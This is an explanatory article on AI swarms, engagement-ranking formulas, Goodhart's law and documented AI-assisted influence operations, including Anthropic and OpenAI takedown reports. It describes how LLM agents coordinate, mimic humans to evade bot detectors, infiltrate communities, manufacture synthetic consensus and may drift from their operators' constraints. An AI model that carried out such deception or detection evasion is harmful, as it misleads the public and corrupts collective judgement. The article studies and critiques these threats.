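# AI swarms and the pressure to optimise mass culture, communication and consumption

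## What the claim says and the ideas behind it

An AI swarm is a group of AI agents (programs that can post, search or buy) that coordinate with each other, keep lasting identities and adapt to the responses they get. Since the mid-2020s, researchers have warned that such swarms could change what large populations say, value, watch and buy. A related worry, which applies even without swarms, is about the software that ranks posts and products by the responses they get, and the many people and programs that compete for a high rank.

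In the deliberate version of the claim, an operator runs a swarm to manipulate people. Suppose a property developer wants a town to drop its objections to a car park, and sets up 200 accounts in the town's online groups. One claims to be a retired nurse, another a father of three. For months they chat about football and bin collections. Then they start complaining about parking, in different words and on different days. Software tracks which complaints draw agreement and has the accounts post more of those. Residents conclude that their neighbours have changed their minds. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this false agreement synthetic consensus.

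In the undirected version nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. Someone who makes cooking videos asks a chatbot for thirty titles, tries several and keeps the one that most people click. Ten thousand other cooks do the same. If titles that promise a disaster get more clicks than titles that name the dish, the cooking section slowly fills up with disasters, and viewers' idea of a normal cooking video may move with it. None of the cooks chose that result, and plenty of them may dislike it. (At its most extreme this becomes the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe, in which people lose influence over culture and the economy bit by bit.)

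Both stories rely on language models. Developers train them on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. ChatGPT is a familiar product built on such a model. An AI agent runs a language model in a loop, in which the model receives a goal and the current state of the task, picks an action such as posting a comment, receives the outcome, and picks again.

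*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) requires the agents in a swarm to share information, adapt to feedback and have some autonomy. It distinguishes swarms from automated botnets, from sets of invented personas that human operators still largely direct, and from human campaigns that only use AI to write. At the highest level it describes, the agents also revise their intermediate goals and hand tasks to one another. The developer's 200 accounts would count as a swarm only if software mostly directed them.

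People mostly see this material in a ranked feed, a stream of posts that an algorithm chooses and orders. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. *The 2021 RecSys Challenge Dataset* (2021) describes the choice between the two on Twitter at the time and defines engagement as liking, replying, reposting, or reposting with a comment. In wider use, the term also includes clicks and time spent.

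### Selection among variants

The developer and the cooks both produce variants, measure the response and keep the winner. Optimisation pressure means this repeated selection of whatever scores best on a measure, and it grows with the number of variants and rounds.

An example with invented assumptions shows the rough sizes involved. Suppose a cook drafts many titles, each with a score for how readily people click it, and the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread; about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for how far above the average the best of n draws is expected to be, in standard deviations: (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The result is about 1.5 for the best of 10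 titles, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

Now suppose titles also differ in how misleading they are, and that misleadingness has a correlation of 0.3 with the score, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a joint bell curve, the winner's expected misleadingness is 0.3 times its lead in score. For the best of 1,000 drafts, that is 0.3 × 3.2, or roughly 1 standard deviation above average. The cook asked only for clicks but gets a title more misleading than about 84% of the drafts.

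The returns diminish quickly. Going from one draft to 10 adds 1.5 standard deviations, going from 10 to 100 adds about 1, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7. Even a million drafts would gain only 4.9 in total. Schroeder and colleagues write that swarms may run millions of small tests, but that number alone is less impressive than it sounds.

Repeating the selection can help more than choosing once from a larger batch. If the cook takes the winner of 100 titles, writes 100 variations on it and picks again, the final winner's expected lead over the average original title is about 5 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 for choosing once among 200. This assumes that the new drafts vary as widely around the winner as the old ones did around the average, and that the test measures appeal without error. In practice the gain is smaller, because variety runs out and some of any winner's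 lead is luck. Still, automation seems to matter more for making repeated rounds easy than for making each batch larger.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A click is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether a viewer was glad to have watched. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

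This can happen in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, and each has a plausible counterpart in media:

- Regressional: proxy and goal correlate imperfectly. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players who are, on average, less good than their height would suggest. The same goes for the most-clicked video.
- Extremal: the relation holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. An extra half hour of viewing may well mean more enjoyment, but six hours a night probably means something else.
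- Causal: someone raises the measure without touching the goal. Videos that start by themselves collect views without anybody liking them more.
- Adversarial: other parties learn what the measure is and game it. A swarm that likes its own posts supplies false signs of interest to a ranking system that nobody built to deceive, so here the deliberate and undirected versions of the claim run together.

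How badly optimising a proxy goes wrong depends on how the proxy's error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law* uses a simple model in which the measure M equals the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. If ξ follows a bell curve, optimising M causes only a very weak version of the problem. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than a bell curve allows, and more common than extreme values of G, then M and G are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression under increasingly harsh selection, with optimising the proxy becoming first useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. The cooking example was therefore a mild case, since it used bell curves throughout. Online attention may be a worse one, because a handful of items can draw enormous responses.

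Several studies have tried to measure how far engagement differs from what people say they want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). Researchers used a questionnaire to score each person on 19 basic values, then scored the posts in that person's ranked feed and in the feed of accounts they followed. The ranking was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants re-ranked their own feeds by values they chose, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) themselves distinguished content that gets engagement from content an ideal feed would put first.

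However, a questionnaire is a proxy too. People may report nobler tastes than they have, and someone who argues with opponents every evening might miss them if they left. These findings show that the two measures disagree, but not which is closer to what is good for the person.

### How a feed scores a post

X publishes the core of its method. For each reader and each candidate post, a model predicts the probability of various actions: a like, a reply, a repost, a block, a report and so on. X (2026) gives the rule for combining them:

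score = sum of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The weights X released in August 2026 include 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, according to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. The table below uses these four weights to score three posts for one reader. The probabilities are invented, and all three posts come from accounts that the reader follows but that don't follow the reader back.

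| Post | Like (0.5) | Repost (1) | Reply (5) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the harbour | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0.26 |
| Explainer on the town budget | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Sneer at people who live in the town | 3% | 2% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.52 |

The sneer ranks first despite having the fewest expected likes, because its 12% chance of a reply alone adds 0.60 to its score. If the reply weight were cut to 1, the sneer would rank last, with a score of 0.04. If the weights stayed the same but its predicted chance of a report rose from 0.05% to about 0.16%, it would tie with the photograph.

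JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply a prediction about one reader, not a count of likes or reports already received. Dividing 234 by 0.5 therefore doesn't show that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all. After the sum, further adjustments lower the scores of repeated posts by one author, for example, and multiply the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75.

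Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the formula combines a forecast of how likely a reply is, which can be right or wrong, with the platform's judgement of what a reply is worth. X has changed the reply weight since 2023, when it was 13.5. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the public code, the weight on a predicted "not interested" also changed, from about −43 in August 2026 to about −56 by early December.

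Researchers interpret replies differently. Li and Gao class them as slow, thoughtful responses, and likes and reposts as quick reactions. Ziv Epstein, first author of the study of 715 users, sees the heavy weight on replies as part of a loop in which people answer what angers them and get more of it. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely conceded the point in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He said that angry replies had been bringing people more of the same, and that X had since raised the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts. Both interpretations are surely right some of the time, but the formula uses one number for both kinds of reply.

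Li and Gao doubt that better weights would help much, at least against misinformation. In a simulation they built from X's 2023 code, they tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74% of them shifted exposure towards low-credibility sources compared with the original. They attribute this to adding reactions together, which means a surplus of quick reactions can always make up for a lack of considered ones. They got better results with a rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes. However, their simulated users do not change their habits the way real ones might.

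### Measuring what a feed changes

A post's audience may also not grow in proportion to its score. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, readers found that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. Users respond to what they see and the system learns from their responses, so the final boost could be smaller or larger, and finding out would require a test.

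The test is a randomised experiment, which companies call an A/B test. People are randomly assigned to get the changed feed or keep the old one. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average at the start in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the change. The experiment compares only its participants, while the rest of the platform carries on as before.

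Suppose that afterwards 50% of the old-feed group trust their local newspaper and 52% of the new-feed group do. That is a rise of 2 percentage points, the plain difference between two percentages. (It is also a rise of 4 percent, since 2 is 4 percent of 50, and headlines often pick whichever figure sounds bigger.)

The 2 points are an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. The 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points with 1,000 people in each group, and from about 0.6 to 3.4 with 10,000 in each. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. The smaller study's interval includes both zero and 6, so its results are consistent with the feed having no effect and with a rise of 6 points. "No significant effect" often means only that a study was too imprecise to distinguish between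 such possibilities.

Attitude scales have no natural unit, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations. If warmth towards a political party runs from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a change of 2 points is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 54th, while an effect of 1 would move them to about the 84th. Neither the person nor anyone around them would be likely to notice the smaller change.

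### Who acted, what changed and who is responsible

People often confuse three questions about AI and mass influence that need different evidence. Actor attribution means identifying who ran the accounts or produced the content, using evidence such as technical traces, payments and leaked documents. Causal attribution means working out what the content or system changed, compared with what would have happened without it. Responsibility is about who should answer for the effect, legally or morally, which data can't settle without some view about duties.

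Identifying who ran an influence operation, or showing that people saw it, does not prove that it worked. The Russian Internet Research Agency ran one on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and the research that Schroeder and colleagues cite found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout could easily miss.

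In the car park case, by contrast, an experiment might show convincingly that such comments change residents' minds, even if nobody can find out who is behind the accounts. The sneer at the top of the feed has no hidden actor behind it. X wrote the weights, somebody wrote the post, and thousands of readers supplied the angry replies from which the model learned. A good experiment could measure what the ranking did to those readers, but people could still disagree about how to divide the blame among the company, the author and those who replied.

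## The 2026 warning about malicious AI swarms

The deliberate version of the claim reached a wide scientific audience on 22 January 2026, when *Science* published a policy article by Schroeder and colleagues. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. The article contains no new experiment. Schroeder and colleagues argue that one operator can now build a swarm with five dangerous capabilities, that such a swarm can make a fringe position look like common opinion, and that people who believe this false picture will change what they think and do. Each step depends on the one before, and the evidence gets weaker from the first step to the last.

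### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps lasting identities and memory
- works towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content
- adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and human responses
- runs with minimal human oversight
- can deploy across platforms.

Whether any swarms exist depends mostly on the requirement of minimal oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper with the same first author, uses a looser definition that requires only some autonomy, drops the requirement about platforms and treats every property as a matter of degree. This definition is probably more useful for research, because a real campaign is likely to have some of the properties and lack others. It also allows people who agree on all the facts about a campaign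 to disagree about whether it was a swarm.

### The five capabilities

Older networks of fake accounts followed schedules and scripts that people wrote. In a swarm, each agent would adapt to its own surroundings and synchronise with a central program from time to time, so one operator could run thousands of personas. Reasonable evidence exists that language models can coordinate in this way, at least on a small scale. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

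The researchers gave the campaign agents no instructions on how to work together. In one setting the agents received only the goal, and in another they also received a list of their teammates. In the most organised setting they reviewed their results every five rounds and adopted a common strategy. Each setting ran three times, for 50 rounds.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates named | Strategy discussed |
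|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign posts (ordinary agents: about 0.62) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the audience (higher is more varied) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

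Telling the agents who their teammates were made the group about as cohesive as letting them discuss strategy did. Agents began to repost each other and imitate posts that had done well. They developed these tactics on their own, but the researchers had given them the common goal and the hashtag. The coordination had limited effects on everyone else, as the better-organised campaigns got more reposts but not more comments or a wider audience.

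Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to map who follows whom, identify communities and their beliefs, and win followers there with tailored posts. In support, they cite a model from the research group of Filippo Menczer, one of their co-authors. In *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2023) added about 500 simulated fake accounts to a network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts. Each user in the model has a feed of 15 posts. At every step, a user either writes something new or reposts an item from the feed, and is more likely to repost items that are appealing, recent and popular among the accounts they follow. The researchers assumed that posts from fake accounts have zero quality, then measured the average quality of the posts in real users' feeds.

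Infiltration, meaning getting real users to follow the fake accounts, reduced average quality more than any other single tactic. When each user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, quality fell to less than half of what it was without fake accounts. When that chance was 1%, quality fell to a little under 70% of its original level if fake posts got 32 times the exposure of real ones, and to about 70% if every fake post was irresistible. Combining all the tactics, with a 10% chance of following, reduced quality to 30% of its original level.

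With 500 fake accounts, a 10% chance of following each one means the average user follows about 50 of them alongside about 180 real accounts, so more than a fifth of the accounts in their feed are fake. The model assumes this level of infiltration and calculates the consequences. It isn't evidence of whether AI agents could persuade so many people to follow them, which is the capability in question. The model also assumes that users never unfollow or block anyone.

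Unexpectedly, targeting influential accounts did less harm overall than spreading followers at random, because the bad posts piled up in a few feeds and didn't reach most of the network. But the targeted users ended up worse off, which may be enough for someone who doesn't need to reach everybody, such as the developer in the car park example.

Human-like mimicry matters because detection software looks for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Agents can vary their slang, posting times and profile pictures. The evidence is mixed. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaign posts were far more alike than ordinary posts, which would make them easier to catch, but nobody had asked the agents for variety, so this may only be their default. Menczer, writing in Salon, reports that detectors, including one from the same group, could not tell the AI-run accounts in a real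 cryptocurrency scam from human ones. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* points out that models perform worse in many African languages, where mistakes could give a fake persona away, but moderation and detection software also performs worse in those languages.

The fourth capability is self-optimisation, in which a swarm tests messages on its audience and spreads the most successful ones. Extra variants bring shrinking gains, as shown earlier, and audience size sets another limit. Suppose 5% of viewers like one message and 5.5% like another. An operator needs about 31,000 viewers for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. A million such tests would take more than 60 billion views. Operators who accept more mistakes or look for bigger differences need far fewer, so the limit is flexible, but it is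 most restrictive in small communities. Likes are also only a proxy for changed minds, which a swarm can't observe directly. The version of the article that Schroeder and colleagues deposited at City St George's, University of London, adds cautions that the printed one lacks. It says that people will still steer swarms in the near term, and that even self-optimising swarms cannot improve without measurable feedback.

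Finally, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm, whose agents don't get tired, could stay in a community for long periods and slowly alter its language, symbols and sense of identity. This seems the hardest of the five to test. A proper experiment would have to run for years inside a community whose members didn't know about it, and few ethics boards would allow that.

### Why a false crowd misleads

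The five capabilities matter because together they could produce synthetic consensus. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that post the same narrative in unrelated communities, word it differently each time, and like each other's posts. The narrative then seems to have support from all sides of politics.

People have good reason to pay attention to how many others agree. If a hundred neighbours independently conclude that a junction is dangerous, it probably is. The average of many judgements can be more accurate than an expert's because some people guess too high and others too low. These errors cancel out, but errors that people share do not.

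Statisticians can put a number on this. If n judgements are equally reliable and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent judgements:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If 100 judgements have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones. Asking more people hardly helps, since a thousand judgements would be equivalent to only 4.98 independent ones, and the figure can never pass 5 at that correlation.

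Suppose 100 residents estimate how many parking spaces their town needs, and each is typically off by 50. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by 5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically off by about 23. A councillor who assumes independence will put a margin of about 10 spaces on the estimate when it should be about 45. The councillor's best guess may be the same either way, but the councillor will be much too confident in it.

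A swarm is worse than this example because its errors all point in the direction the operator chose, which moves the average. If 80 of the 100 voices belong to the developer's accounts and 20 to real residents, the average is four fifths of the way from the residents' figure to the developer's.

Correlated errors also occur without swarms, for example among neighbours who read the same newspaper. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019), in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, cite research in which people who saw each other's beliefs became more alike, more confident and less accurate. They also note that social influence can improve a group's judgement when the network is decentralised, but that errors grow when a few central members dominate. A swarm would in effect be a single dominant member that looks like many ordinary ones.

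Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence", but cite no study for this. The laboratory work they do cite, in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs, tested conversation with a model rather than exposure to a false crowd of strangers who appear to agree online. The calculation above shows what someone loses by trusting such a crowd, but not how many people would trust it.

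### Simulated beliefs and human beliefs

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, tried to follow a campaign from planning to changed beliefs. Three of them also signed the *Science* article. Their main runs had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign accounts, with a language model choosing what each account did. A separate AI manager reviewed progress and sent guidance to the campaign accounts. One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another attacked trust in public institutions. Each campaign ran 13 times, and each run had a matching run with the same civilians but no campaign.

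Compared with the matching runs, average support for eating insects rose by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust in Russia also rose by 0.13, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. A larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts, showed only that the software can operate at that size.

A "belief" in this simulation is a number that a formula updates. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as judge rates features such as its relevance and persuasiveness. The program multiplies the persuasiveness rating by the civilian's trust in the source, a weight for repetition, a preset update rate and a few other factors, then raises or lowers the civilian's number by the result. Doubling the preset rate would roughly double the shifts, even with identical posts. All three shifts were statistically significant, meaning they recurred reliably from run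 to run. That consistency is not evidence of how people would respond, and Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of adding 1,000 accounts that push one message, because the matching runs had no campaign accounts at all. Testing what makes swarms special would require a third set of runs with the same number of accounts controlled by a simple script.

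A related problem affects the experiment by Orlando and colleagues. More than 80% of the sympathetic agents adopted the campaign's hashtag after seeing at most ten campaign posts. But each agent was a language model given a prompt that described a partisan, and that prompt alone may have led it to repeat partisan material. Real partisans might not adopt the hashtag because their friends could object, they have other things to do, or they dislike hashtags. To use simulated citizens as a forecast, researchers would need to run the same campaign on real people and check that the responses matched, which is seldom ethical for a hostile campaign.

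Simulations are still useful for exposing assumptions and checking whether a measure works. In the *IO Factory* runs, trust in Russia and support for eating insects moved by the same amount, yet civilians' own posts mentioned Russia about three times as often. Because the simulation let researchers read every belief directly, it showed that the volume of talk was a poor guide to how far beliefs had moved.

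### Tipping a norm

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could change norms as well as opinions. Norms are the shared expectations about what people do and may say. The idea comes from research on critical mass. If enough members of a group stubbornly follow a new convention, the others find it easier to switch than to keep the old one.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this on groups made up entirely of language models. In the standard version, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters as a "name". Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained the results of its last five meetings but didn't mention any wider group. Even so, the whole group settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.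 Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups also developed preferences that their individual members lacked. In one test, agents picked M and Q about equally often when they had no memory of earlier meetings. By the third meeting they favoured M, because the model reacted differently to the same history of success and failure depending on the letter. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this bias.

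The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that would convert everyone else. That number ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. With one model, the agents abandoned the weaker letter without any being added. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite laboratory experiments on people that point to a threshold of about 25%, and studies of real social change with estimates from 0.3% to 40%.

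If the 25% figure carried over to online discussion, small communities would be the most exposed. The developer's 200 accounts would reach it in a forum where 600 residents post, but would be a tiny share of the users on a national platform. The figure probably doesn't carry over, because players in these games gain by matching a stranger and have no reason to prefer one option. A resident who opposes a car park has reasons to, and gains nothing by agreeing with a new account. The result may apply better to arbitrary matters such as slang, or to opinions that people already hold but hesitate to express.

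The experiment is more directly relevant to another part of the *Science* article, where Schroeder and colleagues cite it for the possibility that a swarm could form its own norms and drift from the constraints its operator set. Both the claim and the experiment concern groups of language models, but picking letters is very different from running a campaign.

### What the harms depend on

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they list "conditional claims that may materialize". They expect these harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to establish who is behind it. They also describe trends that could limit the harms: people are growing more sceptical of unverified content, some are moving to smaller communities, and professional news outlets may regain trust. Platforms also have a motive to intervene, because they lose money if users leave in disgust. But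 Schroeder and colleagues suspect that platforms would settle for a tolerable amount of fakery.

Distrust is hard to count as protection. If residents stop believing unknown accounts, the car park campaign fails, but they also ignore a real newcomer with a good argument, and other users may accuse that person of being a bot. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may even welcome exposure for this reason. The warning is therefore hard to test, because a deceived public and a cynical one would both seem to confirm it. Both could happen at once, to different people, but the argument would be more precise if it included a prediction of which to expect, and where.

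Some of the harms don't require anyone to be fooled about public opinion. Thousands of personas could bombard a journalist or a local politician with abuse that looks like spontaneous anger, and the target might leave public life before anyone worked out that it was coordinated. Of the article's predictions, this one seems to have the fewest doubtful steps. The article also warns that swarms could flood the web with text for future language models to learn from, as the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already appears to do.

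The effects also depend on how people get their news. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* gives an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide. Radio remained the most common source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. Both facts limit how many people a swarm could reach directly. But journalists, officials and teachers are more likely than most people to be online, and a radio presenter who mistakes synthetic consensus for public opinion may repeat it to listeners who cannot inspect the accounts behind it.

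According to the same paper, there was no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Menczer, though, writes in Salon that the threat is "no longer theoretical" and that such tactics already seem to be in use. Both can be true if people still direct the accounts that use those tactics. The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because a good swarm would be hard to spot and researchers have lost much of their access to platform data, but it is hardly a sign that swarms are there.

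*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* predicts that operations combining people and models will come first. People would supply judgement, local knowledge, established accounts and credibility, while models would produce text in volume, translate it and reword it repeatedly. Many of these operations would not be swarms under the definition in *Science*.

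## AI-assisted influence operations found so far

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its fake American accounts before language models could write the posts, so its 2016 Twitter campaign provides a baseline for operations that use AI. Researchers detected no effect of the campaign on opinions or turnout. However, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's posts, so an average user in that 1% saw about 230 times as many of them as an average user outside it. A survey of 1,500 people would include only about 15 of these heavily exposed users, too few to detect anything but an enormous change in them. The finding is therefore decent evidence against a large effect on voters in general, but much weaker evidence about the heavily exposed group.

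AI has since become common in such operations. Every covert influence network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used it in some way, even if only for a profile picture. *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (Mako, 2026) reports that AI was used in one in four of the foreign operations that the European Union's diplomatic service detected in 2025. The two figures cover different operations and periods, and neither measures how much difference the AI made.

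Investigators often rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, content stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its original community. A Category Three operation usually appears on several platforms and shows some sign of a real audience, while a Category Five operation may have drawn comments from politicians. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone believed the content, and none of the company investigations below measured a change in belief.

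### AI as writer and editor

A company that makes a language model can sometimes detect an operation before it starts, because the operators type their plans into the chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases in which operators used the company's model, Claude.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Main use of Claude | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
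| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from a research group | Scripts, staff contracts, scoring of employees | 4 |
| Russian state media desks | Own detection | Translating and editing news | None given |
| Three Iranian state bodies | Own investigation | Campaign plans, manuals, posts | 3 |
| Bangladeshi operator backing the Awami League | Own investigation | Fake news in fixed batches | 3 |
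| Operation linked to UAE officials | Own investigation | Briefings, human-rights reports under a false identity | 3 |
| French advertising agency | Own investigation | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish technology firm targeting Malaysia | Own detection | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Iranian opposition group | Own investigation | Agent that impersonated an activist | 2 |
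| Kenyan marketer | Tip from OpenAI | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |

In the operation with the highest rating, a Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to turn talking points into scripts that the FM station Radio Lengo Songo broadcast daily. The operator also used Claude to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. At the Russian state media desks, the output that Anthropic could trace ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that aired. AI let one employee do more work in these cases, but the stations and channels already had audiences.

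OpenAI reported a similar pattern in October 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, one Russian operation ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. It was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category Five. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

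The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made propaganda was a small part of the work. These reports are evidence of what the operators wanted their superiors to believe. Some operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had not been involved in but could take credit for. OpenAI therefore looked for outside traces, such as the Peruvian press coverage, but could not corroborate everything.

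An Iranian operation in the same investigation used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. It placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven invented bylines. OpenAI found that campaigns seemed to reach more people when they got false stories into established media than when they relied on fake accounts.

Two Chinese operations took the second route. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who generated short comments and cartoons for fake accounts on X. One operation blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most posts that OpenAI found drew little or no response. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI has an interest in the subject, since it raises money to build data centres, but also that OpenAI did not attribute American opposition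 to data centres to foreign propaganda. Many people had already complained about their bills, so a rise in opposition after the posts would not have shown that the posts caused it.

Some influence operations use AI for only a small part of the writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI sampled were copies of real academics' work. ChatGPT wrote the posts that advertised them. Meta followed up information from OpenAI and found that the network had spent about $6,400 on advertising and had about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. That is at least $16 per follower, although some of the money presumably bought views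 from people who didn't follow. The network's Telegram channels had more followers, with 10,000 to 20,000 each. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* says the institute has disputed press reporting on the case.

### Personas under central control

The fox8 botnet was an early case of a whole network using a language model to write its posts. In mid-2023 the researchers Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for ChatGPT refusals that had been posted without the operators noticing. This led them to more than 1,000 accounts that promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites. The accounts replied to each other and reposted each other's material, and Menczer writes in Salon that this manipulated the platform's ranking so that more people saw them. The accounts gained significant numbers of followers. The study examined how the network behaved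 and whether software could detect it, but did not measure how many readers fell for the scam.

Later networks have more varied content and a business behind them. The French agency in Anthropic's table published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different countries. About 70 matching X accounts spread the articles, and more than 250 others commented on them. Anthropic found little response from real readers, though it stopped the operation early.

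Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts run by an Israeli influence-for-hire operation. Clusters of fake accounts posted relevant, software-generated comments under posts from the network's main accounts to make those accounts look popular. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, which is a lot for this kind of operation. However, the follower count does not show how many followers were people, or how many of those people read the posts.

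The services sell commercial as well as political promotion. The Kenyan marketer used the same workflow to advertise shops and to praise a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, with instructions to make the posts look like spontaneous comments. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), leaked documents suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

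Goodhart's law can work against the customers too. The Turkish firm's software included a setting for how many artificial views a client's posts should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. A customer who judged the service by views would have counted artificial views as success.

Text is now so easy to produce that working accounts may be the scarcer resource. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to let them age before use. An account that has existed quietly for two years looks less suspicious than a new one when it starts arguing about an election.

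### Closer to a swarm

An influence operation can be automated without having much autonomy. The Bangladeshi operator used one program to request 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and another to schedule the videos for YouTube. The system could run unattended for weeks, but it repeated a fixed routine and had no apparent way to learn from its audience.

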